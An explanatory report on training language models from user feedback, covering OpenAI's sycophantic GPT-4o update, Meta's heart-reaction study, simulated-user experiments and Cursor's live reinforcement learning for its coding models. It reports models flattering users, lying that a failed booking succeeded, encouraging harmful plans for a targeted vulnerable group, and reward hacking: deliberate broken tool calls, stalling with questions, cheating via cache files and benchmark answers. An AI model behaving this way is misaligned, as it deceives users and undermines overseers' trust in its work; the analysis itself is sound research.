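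The training formula in the first section had a single reward, $r$. OpenAI uses several, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of reward $r_i$. OpenAI has not published its formula or its weights, but it did explain that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

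The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.7 for the flattering one. The reward from user ratings is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the two weights add up to 1, the totals are:

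| Weight on user ratings (illustration) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The user ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher than the candid one, while the primary reward scores it only 0.1 lower. The flattering answer therefore gets the higher combined score once user ratings have more than a quarter of the weight, even if the primary reward still has most of it. Training depends on the differences between answers' scores, so a reward with large differences has more influence than its weight suggests.

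This also happens if the developer leaves the primary reward's weight unchanged and adds user ratings at more than a third of that weight.

The table also suggests how changes that look harmless one at a time can cause trouble together. If three changes each moved 10% of the weight to user ratings, a developer who tested them separately would see the candid answer win every time, but it would lose with all three in place. OpenAI similarly reported that the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among other things, and that each had looked beneficial by itself.

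### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published an experiment that varied only the weight on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About one in 1,000 messages gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one.

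Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), based on paid annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding them up for every answer, so the weights don't work exactly as in the example above.) It tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

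| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and started saying goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered line after line of gibberish with farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

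The reward model also had more serious problems than the goodbyes. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people seldom gave refusals a heart. Safety scores fell slightly in both versions trained on hearts.

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and the change in tone affected far more conversations than that. Han and colleagues preferred the weight of 0.1, which raised approval with a much smaller loss of helpfulness. Their results suggest that user approval can be useful as a minor part of the reward, provided that other rewards cover accuracy and safety and someone reads the output.

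### Why OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release

The update passed all of OpenAI's usual release checks. It generally scored well on the prepared question sets, including those on behaviour. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

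The A/B test results also looked good, but this was almost inevitable because the test measured the same user approval that the training had just rewarded. Four employees told the Times that testers preferred this version, known as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day, which is a slightly different measure but still a form of approval.

Meta's data show that such a test may add little independent information. When Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. This helps a company predict its users' reactions, but a live test that counts hearts is unlikely to reveal a fault that the reward model has missed.

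Only the hands-on testing gave a warning. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Times, however, cited three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers from users than to the unease of a few specialists, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

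### What OpenAI didn't establish

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and used phrases like "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with each change left out in turn, which would have shown how much each contributed. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. This fits the company's account, but it can't be the full explanation if GG was already sycophantic, unless OpenAI had also trained GG on ratings. The company's two posts don't settle whether it had. The second describes the thumbs data as an additional reward introduced in this update, while the first describes learning from thumbs as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models.

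It is also unclear why the testers liked a model that so many people then complained about. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority. People may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Or the testers may have liked HH for its other improvements and not marked it down for flattery.

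### Do people reward flattery?

People tend to prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morals.

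People still prefer sycophantic chatbots when they can compare them directly with others. In one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up may therefore reflect how the user felt more than whether the answer helped.

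More flattery doesn't always raise ratings, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personalities: one that put accuracy first, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a default with no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one of the four. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, but the sycophantic versions did no better than the default.

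In a separate test where a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accurate version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. Participants never saw that test, so they didn't knowingly choose falsehoods. They may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement, but Naveed and Fain could not separate the two.

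Other studies also find a limit to how much people like sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made economic and social decisions, some with help from a chatbot. People found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last result was only marginally significant.

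These results are compatible if people like agreement up to a point and ordinary chatbots are already near that point. The ordinary chatbot in the Conlon and Schwardmann experiment gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. Training on ratings would then make a blunt model more flattering, but only up to a point. This makes it harder to attribute HH's success in the A/B test to flattery alone.

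An agreeable chatbot can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary version of their chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82.3% had expected it to move people further apart. The more sycophantic version removed most of this benefit, and its results were not significantly different from having no chatbot.

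### Ratings of harmful conversations

A more serious problem, seen in real conversations, is that people can only mark down harm they notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

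The team then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when people had acted on the AI's words, or adopted its value judgments, in ways that conflicted with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by people's expressions of regret. Still, the contrast makes sense, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory with a chatbot's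 help has no reason to complain about the chatbot.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, they generated up to 32 responses and let the reward model pick the best. The share of harmful answers did not change much. The reward model didn't favour them as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did little to reduce them.

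### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when training relies heavily on ratings the model can exploit. The experiments used simulated users because testing this on real people would have been unethical.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its answers. The researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model on them with a method called KTO. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas the preference methods in the first section need pairs of answers. They repeated the process with the updated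 model until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted approval for things like drug use or violence and rewarded the model for giving it. It learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. (Even without a lie, politeness can lead people to thank a chatbot for a failed attempt.)
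- In advice about a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political discussions, users rewarded agreement. The model learned to endorse even extreme opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

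Most real users probably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users exploitable and had the rest reward good advice. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. The model did not need to be told outright that these users were gullible.

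A large honest majority will average out a few bad ratings if the model must treat everyone alike. But if the bad ratings come from a recognisable group, the model can earn the most reward by learning a separate behaviour for that group.

Neither of the obvious remedies worked reliably. Adding standard safety data made little difference, even when it was up to 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying about success but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

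Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the damage. Scores often barely changed after training, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety data raised some models' benchmark scores without improving their behavior in the therapy conversations. A company that adds a general sycophancy test, as OpenAI later did, could therefore still miss a model that flatters only a few vulnerable people.

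The experiment shows what training on exploitable ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are, because the researchers built them into the simulation. They also admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. Later work with real users supports the basic mechanism but has found milder effects. Meta's chatbot became overly cheerful and said goodbye too often, and GPT-4o began to flatter users. The Claude data suggest that some real users reward harmful answers. None of this later work tested whether a deployed model had learned to single out vulnerable users.

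### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known faults. In its first post, it had already said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities.

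OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its slower "thinking" version. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

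These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself. The figures may also overstate the change if training and testing used similar scoring methods, much as BlenderBot's reward model gave inflated scores to responses it had helped select. A sycophancy score also can't detect other side effects, such as the habit of mentioning goblins that went unnoticed with a later OpenAI reward.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 customers could choose a friendlier personality, and that the head of ChatGPT had told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to this message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so the company evidently still had a commercial reason to favour responses that users liked.

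OpenAI did extend its tests to related problems. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 version of ChatGPT's models, includes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but has no section on sycophancy.

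In those simulations, the share of acceptable responses about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the more capable of the two new ones. Live tests with real users showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI released the model while it investigated the discrepancy. This partly resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also gave good live results more weight than a warning from another test. This time, however, the live tests checked for harmful responses instead of relying only on whether people liked the model.

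### Has sycophancy fallen?

Sycophancy has probably fallen in OpenAI's models since GPT-4o, but there is no clear decline across the industry. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether stored memories about a user lead to sycophantic answers, as OpenAI suspected they might. GPT-4o failed 69.5% of the time and GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, 36.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 68.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 95.5% and Grok 4 99.0%. When GPT-5.2 had three attempts at each case, it failed at least once in 59.0% of cases.

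Google's models became more sycophantic and then recovered. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The scores for Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 are not significantly different.

In the broadest comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. They measured how one-sided the advice was, so a model could stop overpraising bad business plans and still score no better.

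A developer can remove much of the remaining sycophancy, at least in some models. In Naveed and Fain's tests, an instruction to put accuracy first raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9%, with almost no effect on its answers to neutral questions. But people found the version with this instruction less respectful and less satisfying, so a company that chose between the two by user ratings would probably keep the less accurate one.

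## Cursor's coding models, retrained from user behaviour several times a day

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Few programmers stop to rate a line of code, so the company learns from what they do with it, and has retrained two models on this implicit feedback several times a day. This is the fastest publicly documented cycle of its kind in a commercial product. Tab suggests the next bit of code while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. Live training seems to have improved Composer slightly, but it also produced two cases of reward hacking.

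### Tab and the option of suggesting nothing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If a suggestion appears, they can ignore it or accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't guess what the programmer wants, so Tab also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In 2022 GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead built the decision about whether to show a suggestion into the reward used to train Tab.

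In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

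In September 2025, Cursor released a model trained this way, as C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That is reassuring because a model can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only the most obvious code.

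Acceptance doesn't mean the code is right, though. A programmer might miss a bug, or accept a nearly right line because fixing it is quicker than typing it. Tab also gets no feedback on suggestions it withholds, so if it wrongly stopped making some useful kind of suggestion altogether, the data would contain nothing to correct it. Training depends on some randomness in the model's behaviour so that it still makes such suggestions occasionally.

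RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method without Cursor's user base. The team adapted an open-source coding assistant to report whether a programmer accepted each suggestion within ten seconds, but for the experiment, a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on these scores, a small model's average rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above that of a model about 20 times its size. But the team also used model scores for testing, so the result doesn't show that programmers would like the suggestions better.

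### How Composer's five-hour cycle works

Composer takes on bigger jobs. When asked to fix a bug, it might search the code, run commands and edit several files. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, where it is fairly easy to imitate the user's computer but hard to imitate how the user would behave.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how Cursor further trains Composer on real users' reactions. The Cursor app records how people respond to the current checkpoint, and the company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the weights and runs regression tests. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The cycle takes about five hours, compared with one and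 a half to two hours for Tab.

The regression tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that these tasks are larger and vaguer than those in two popular public benchmarks. The median request is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public sets, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. Cursor has other tests for ambiguous requests and for questions the model should answer without changing code. Five hours leaves little time for people to try each checkpoint by hand, so these automatic tests matter a lot.

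Copying a large model to the servers can be slow. Composer 2, released in March 2026, takes up about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explains in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that his company sends only the changes to the weights, which may take up a twentieth of the space.

### Why Cursor needs fresh data, and so much of it

Frequent retraining keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the version of the model being trained. Suppose users' reactions show that Composer should ask more questions. After one update, it may already ask enough. The old conversations still favour more questions, so training on them again could make it ask too many. Only conversations with the new checkpoint can show whether it now does. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-correction as a reason to avoid old data.

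Live training also needs large batches because each reaction is a noisy signal. In a simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times. The average result shows how hard the task is, so it makes a good baseline (the $b$ in the first section's update formula). A real user normally gives the model only one attempt. If that user is unhappy, Composer may have done badly, or the task may have been nearly impossible.

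The improvements are also small. Suppose 10% of responses get a dissatisfied reply, and a new checkpoint reduces this to 9.7%. Each version would need about 80,000 responses for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. An improvement half as large would need four times as many.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live training is "pretty inefficient". Much of the hardware sits idle while Cursor waits for fresh data. Cursor also can't build a model from scratch this way, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it any feedback. Failed attempts in the product spoil users' work, rather than just wasting some computing time as they would in a simulation.

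### What the A/B test measured

Cursor used A/B tests to measure the effect of live training on Composer 1.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, this model had the same starting point as Composer 1 but 20 times as much reinforcement learning. In the tests, live training made Composer's edits persist in the code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups from users by 3.13%, and cut latency by 10.3%.

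These gains are modest but useful. Their reliability is hard to judge because Cursor gave no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. It also didn't say how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent.

An edit can persist because it is good, but also because nobody reviewed it or the programmer abandoned the project. Code with a security hole might persist for years, while a good edit may disappear because the customer wanted something else. Users who are annoyed enough to switch to another tool leave no follow-up message to learn from. Shorter delays are welcome if the quality stays the same, but a model can also save time by checking its work less.

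The A/B test relied on the same general kind of evidence as the training. The test that failed to detect GPT-4o's flattery had the same weakness. Cursor could get more independent evidence by tracking a sample of edits through code review and later bug reports.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing instructions in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data, which probably looked like sensible cleaning. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

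Cursor hasn't published the rewards involved, so suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure −1. If Composer has a chance $q$ of completing a task, the expected reward for a proper attempt is

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1.$$

For a task with a 20% chance of success, this is −0.6. Cursor discarded examples with broken calls, so they had no effect on the weights. With a baseline of zero, that is equivalent to a reward of 0, which is better than −0.6.

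The model could learn to make broken calls even though Cursor had removed the examples of them from training. Each failed attempt made proper attempts at similar tasks less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 1, so the alternatives, including broken calls, became more likely. Because the examples of broken calls were missing, training did nothing to make those calls less likely again. On easy tasks, frequent successes kept proper attempts common, so the habit developed mainly on hard ones.

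Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a proper attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

The same gap in the data could have made Composer look better than it was. Suppose it completes 63 of 70 easy tasks and 6 of 30 hard ones, an overall success rate of 69%. If it then starts making a broken call on every hard task and Cursor discards those examples, the measured success rate rises to 90%, although users get only 63 finished tasks instead of 69. Discarding examples at random would not have caused this bias, which arises because the model's own behaviour determined which examples went missing.

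### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Asking a question didn't lower the reward, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification.

Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. If there is a 40% chance that the user keeps it, its expected reward is −0.2. A question earns 0, so asking has the higher expected reward even if the request was clear.

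Tab's reward also gives 0 for making no suggestion. This does little harm, because the programmer can type the line instead, but when Composer holds back, the job the user asked for is left undone.

Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit "never reverses". Without a change, they say, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share. It hasn't published the new formula.

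One possible fix is to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each question and also give the question credit for the edit that follows. An unnecessary question then leads to a lower total reward than an immediate edit.

| Choice (invented rewards) | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a 20% chance of success: proper attempt | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Same task: broken tool call | 0 | −1 |
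| Clear request, 40% chance that the user keeps the edit: edit | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Same request: ask a question and stop | 0 | −0.3 |

Useful questions would still be worth asking. If the user's answer raised the chance of a successful edit from 40% to 90%, the expected reward for the edit would be 0.8, or 0.5 after subtracting the penalty for asking.

This hack can also inflate the persistence measure. If Composer edits only when a change is safe, a larger share of its edits will survive, even though it does less work. Cursor's A/B results don't include how often each version made an edit, so it's unclear whether this contributed to the 2.28%.

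### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users need working code and won't put up with tricks. They say each attempted hack therefore becomes, in effect, "a bug report" on the training system.

This argument has some merit. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks that earn more reward there. Real work offers fewer opportunities for that kind of cheating. An agent that keeps asking pointless questions will also annoy people quickly.

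But Composer developed both hacks while working with real users. Their annoyance did not affect the reward enough to stop Composer from avoiding edits, and Cursor discovered the problem by tracking how often the model made them. Cursor was also discarding the interactions with broken calls, in which users had the most reason to complain. The company's argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking occurs when it doesn't.

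Cursor has also caught hacks in simulations. While training Composer 2, the team noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor added rewards to discourage such behaviour.

More elaborate cheating appeared in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a working program. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these tricks with AI monitoring tools, without help from users.

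Robinson (2026) gives another example in *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training. Models looked up benchmark answers in a project's version history or on the internet, so Cursor hid the history and limited which websites the models could visit. This made cheating harder but the test less realistic, since programmers can normally use both the version history and the internet.

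In all these cases, the most important factor seems to have been that a person or another program watched things the reward didn't measure. Real users probably help catch hacks that inconvenience them immediately, but they are unlikely to notice a flaw in working code that won't matter until next year.

### What has happened since

Composer has become much better at coding. On CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Little of the last gain can be credited to live training, because Composer 2 also had extensive new training on code and a large amount of simulated practice. The scores don't isolate what users contributed.

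Composer 2.5 relied even more on synthetic tasks, using 25 times as many as Composer 2. Its training also corrected bad tool calls more precisely. One mistake among hundreds of calls hardly changes the reward for a whole task, so Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities at that point without the hint.

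Users still influence training less directly. According to Robinson, Cursor sorts their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then uses this feedback and its A/B tests to design new tests and training tasks. Cursor has also derived smaller models from Composer 2.5, including a reward model and a judge, to help train Composer 2.5's successors. Those smaller models may share some of Composer 2.5's blind spots.

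Cursor used its users' data on a much larger scale for Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering how developers and agents work with code. The data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own codebase, from which most CursorBench tasks come. Robinson had described that codebase as kept out of training. Cursor admitted that the leak gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage, left its CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the code from future training data. The mistake shows how easily a company that trains on this much data can contaminate its own benchmark.

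SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. The launch posts for Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 include no A/B results like those for Composer 1.5, so there is little public evidence on how well live training has worked since March.

The feedback is changing as agents take on longer jobs. In March most users reacted to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expected users to check in less often as tasks grew longer, but to give more informative reactions because they would be judging a finished result. Cassano expected Cursor would eventually have to lengthen the training cycle again because of these longer tasks.

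Lindh writes in *Introducing Projects* that by September, Cursor's agents could work on a project for months, assign tasks to thousands of other agents and do recurring jobs unprompted. People will probably read a smaller share of the code these agents write, so users keeping it will be weaker evidence that it is good. If Cursor counts one agent's decision to keep or reject another's edits as a user's reaction, the implicit feedback also becomes automated input.

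## Learning from what users say next in a conversation

Chatbot users rarely press the rating buttons, but they often reply in ways that show what they thought of an answer, such as typing "that's wrong", "make it shorter" or the same question again. A developer can collect these replies without asking users for extra work. Researchers broadly agree that the replies contain useful information but disagree about whether training on them improves a model.

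### Finding the replies

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared ratings with replies in the logs of a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. The 372 programmers in the sample rated 0.6% of turns. A language model that checked their messages for pleasure or annoyance found one or the other in about 8%, mostly annoyance. Its labels matched human ones 75% of the time. It often labeled pasted error messages as complaints, so the team added a step that set the pasted text aside.

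Most research on ordinary chat uses two public collections. WildChat has over a million conversations from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to share their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models, so many of its users were testing the models rather than trying to get something done.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 LMSYS conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. They sorted the feedback into five kinds, which later studies use.

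| Kind of reply | Invented example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I'm asking about February 1900" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure it's 29?" | 24 |
| Points out the error and corrects it | "No, 1900 wasn't a leap year" | 18 |
| Points out the error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Approves | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Users rarely express approval, probably because satisfied people just leave. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort WildChat messages and found that users expressed approval in only 1.25% of them, while in 26.5% they tried again and gave some feedback. After the fifth turn of a conversation, that second share was 83%.

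Estimates of how often users give feedback depend a lot on what counts as feedback. In about 36% of the follow-up messages in Jin and colleagues' data, the user tries again with feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also used WildChat in *WildReward*, but classed only 17% of follow-ups as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. One of Jin and colleagues' examples of feedback shows why the figures differ. A user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how its different social classes see the practice. The second question could mean that the first answer left something out, or it could just be the next thing the user wanted to know. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement, which counts in the answer's favour, so the same message could count against an answer in one dataset and for it in the other.

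Automatic detection adds more errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model search conversations they had labelled by hand, it flagged 134 replies as feedback, of which 58 were correct. It missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of its false alarms were debatable, but a developer who trains on the output is training on the model's interpretation of users' replies as well as the replies themselves.

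### From a reply to a training example

The simplest approach treats a user's reply as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had apparently approved of. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The original models had no chat training, so training on almost any decent conversations would probably have improved their answers.

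Replies can also be used to train a reward model. Peng and colleagues trained one on 186,000 WildChat replies, graded on four levels from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. Their model did better than several much larger reward models on a test of choosing correct answers over merely polished ones, but worse on another popular benchmark.

Peng and colleagues also found that users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. They corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints, roughly 0.3% of the data. Without that correction, their smaller reward model chose proper refusals only 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%, although it got better at choosing helpful answers when the question was harmless. The faulty labels did so much damage because they were all wrong in the same way on the same narrow subject.

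A good or bad label throws away most of what a reply contains. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, keep more of it by asking how the model would have answered if it had known what the user would say next. For each token $y_i$ of the original answer, they calculate

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, u, y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

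where $x$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the model originally gave "29" a probability of 0.6, but would give it only 0.05 after reading "No, 1900 wasn't a leap year." Then $A_i$ is about −2.5, and training makes "29" less likely. If the user had asked for an unrelated poem instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and training would change little.

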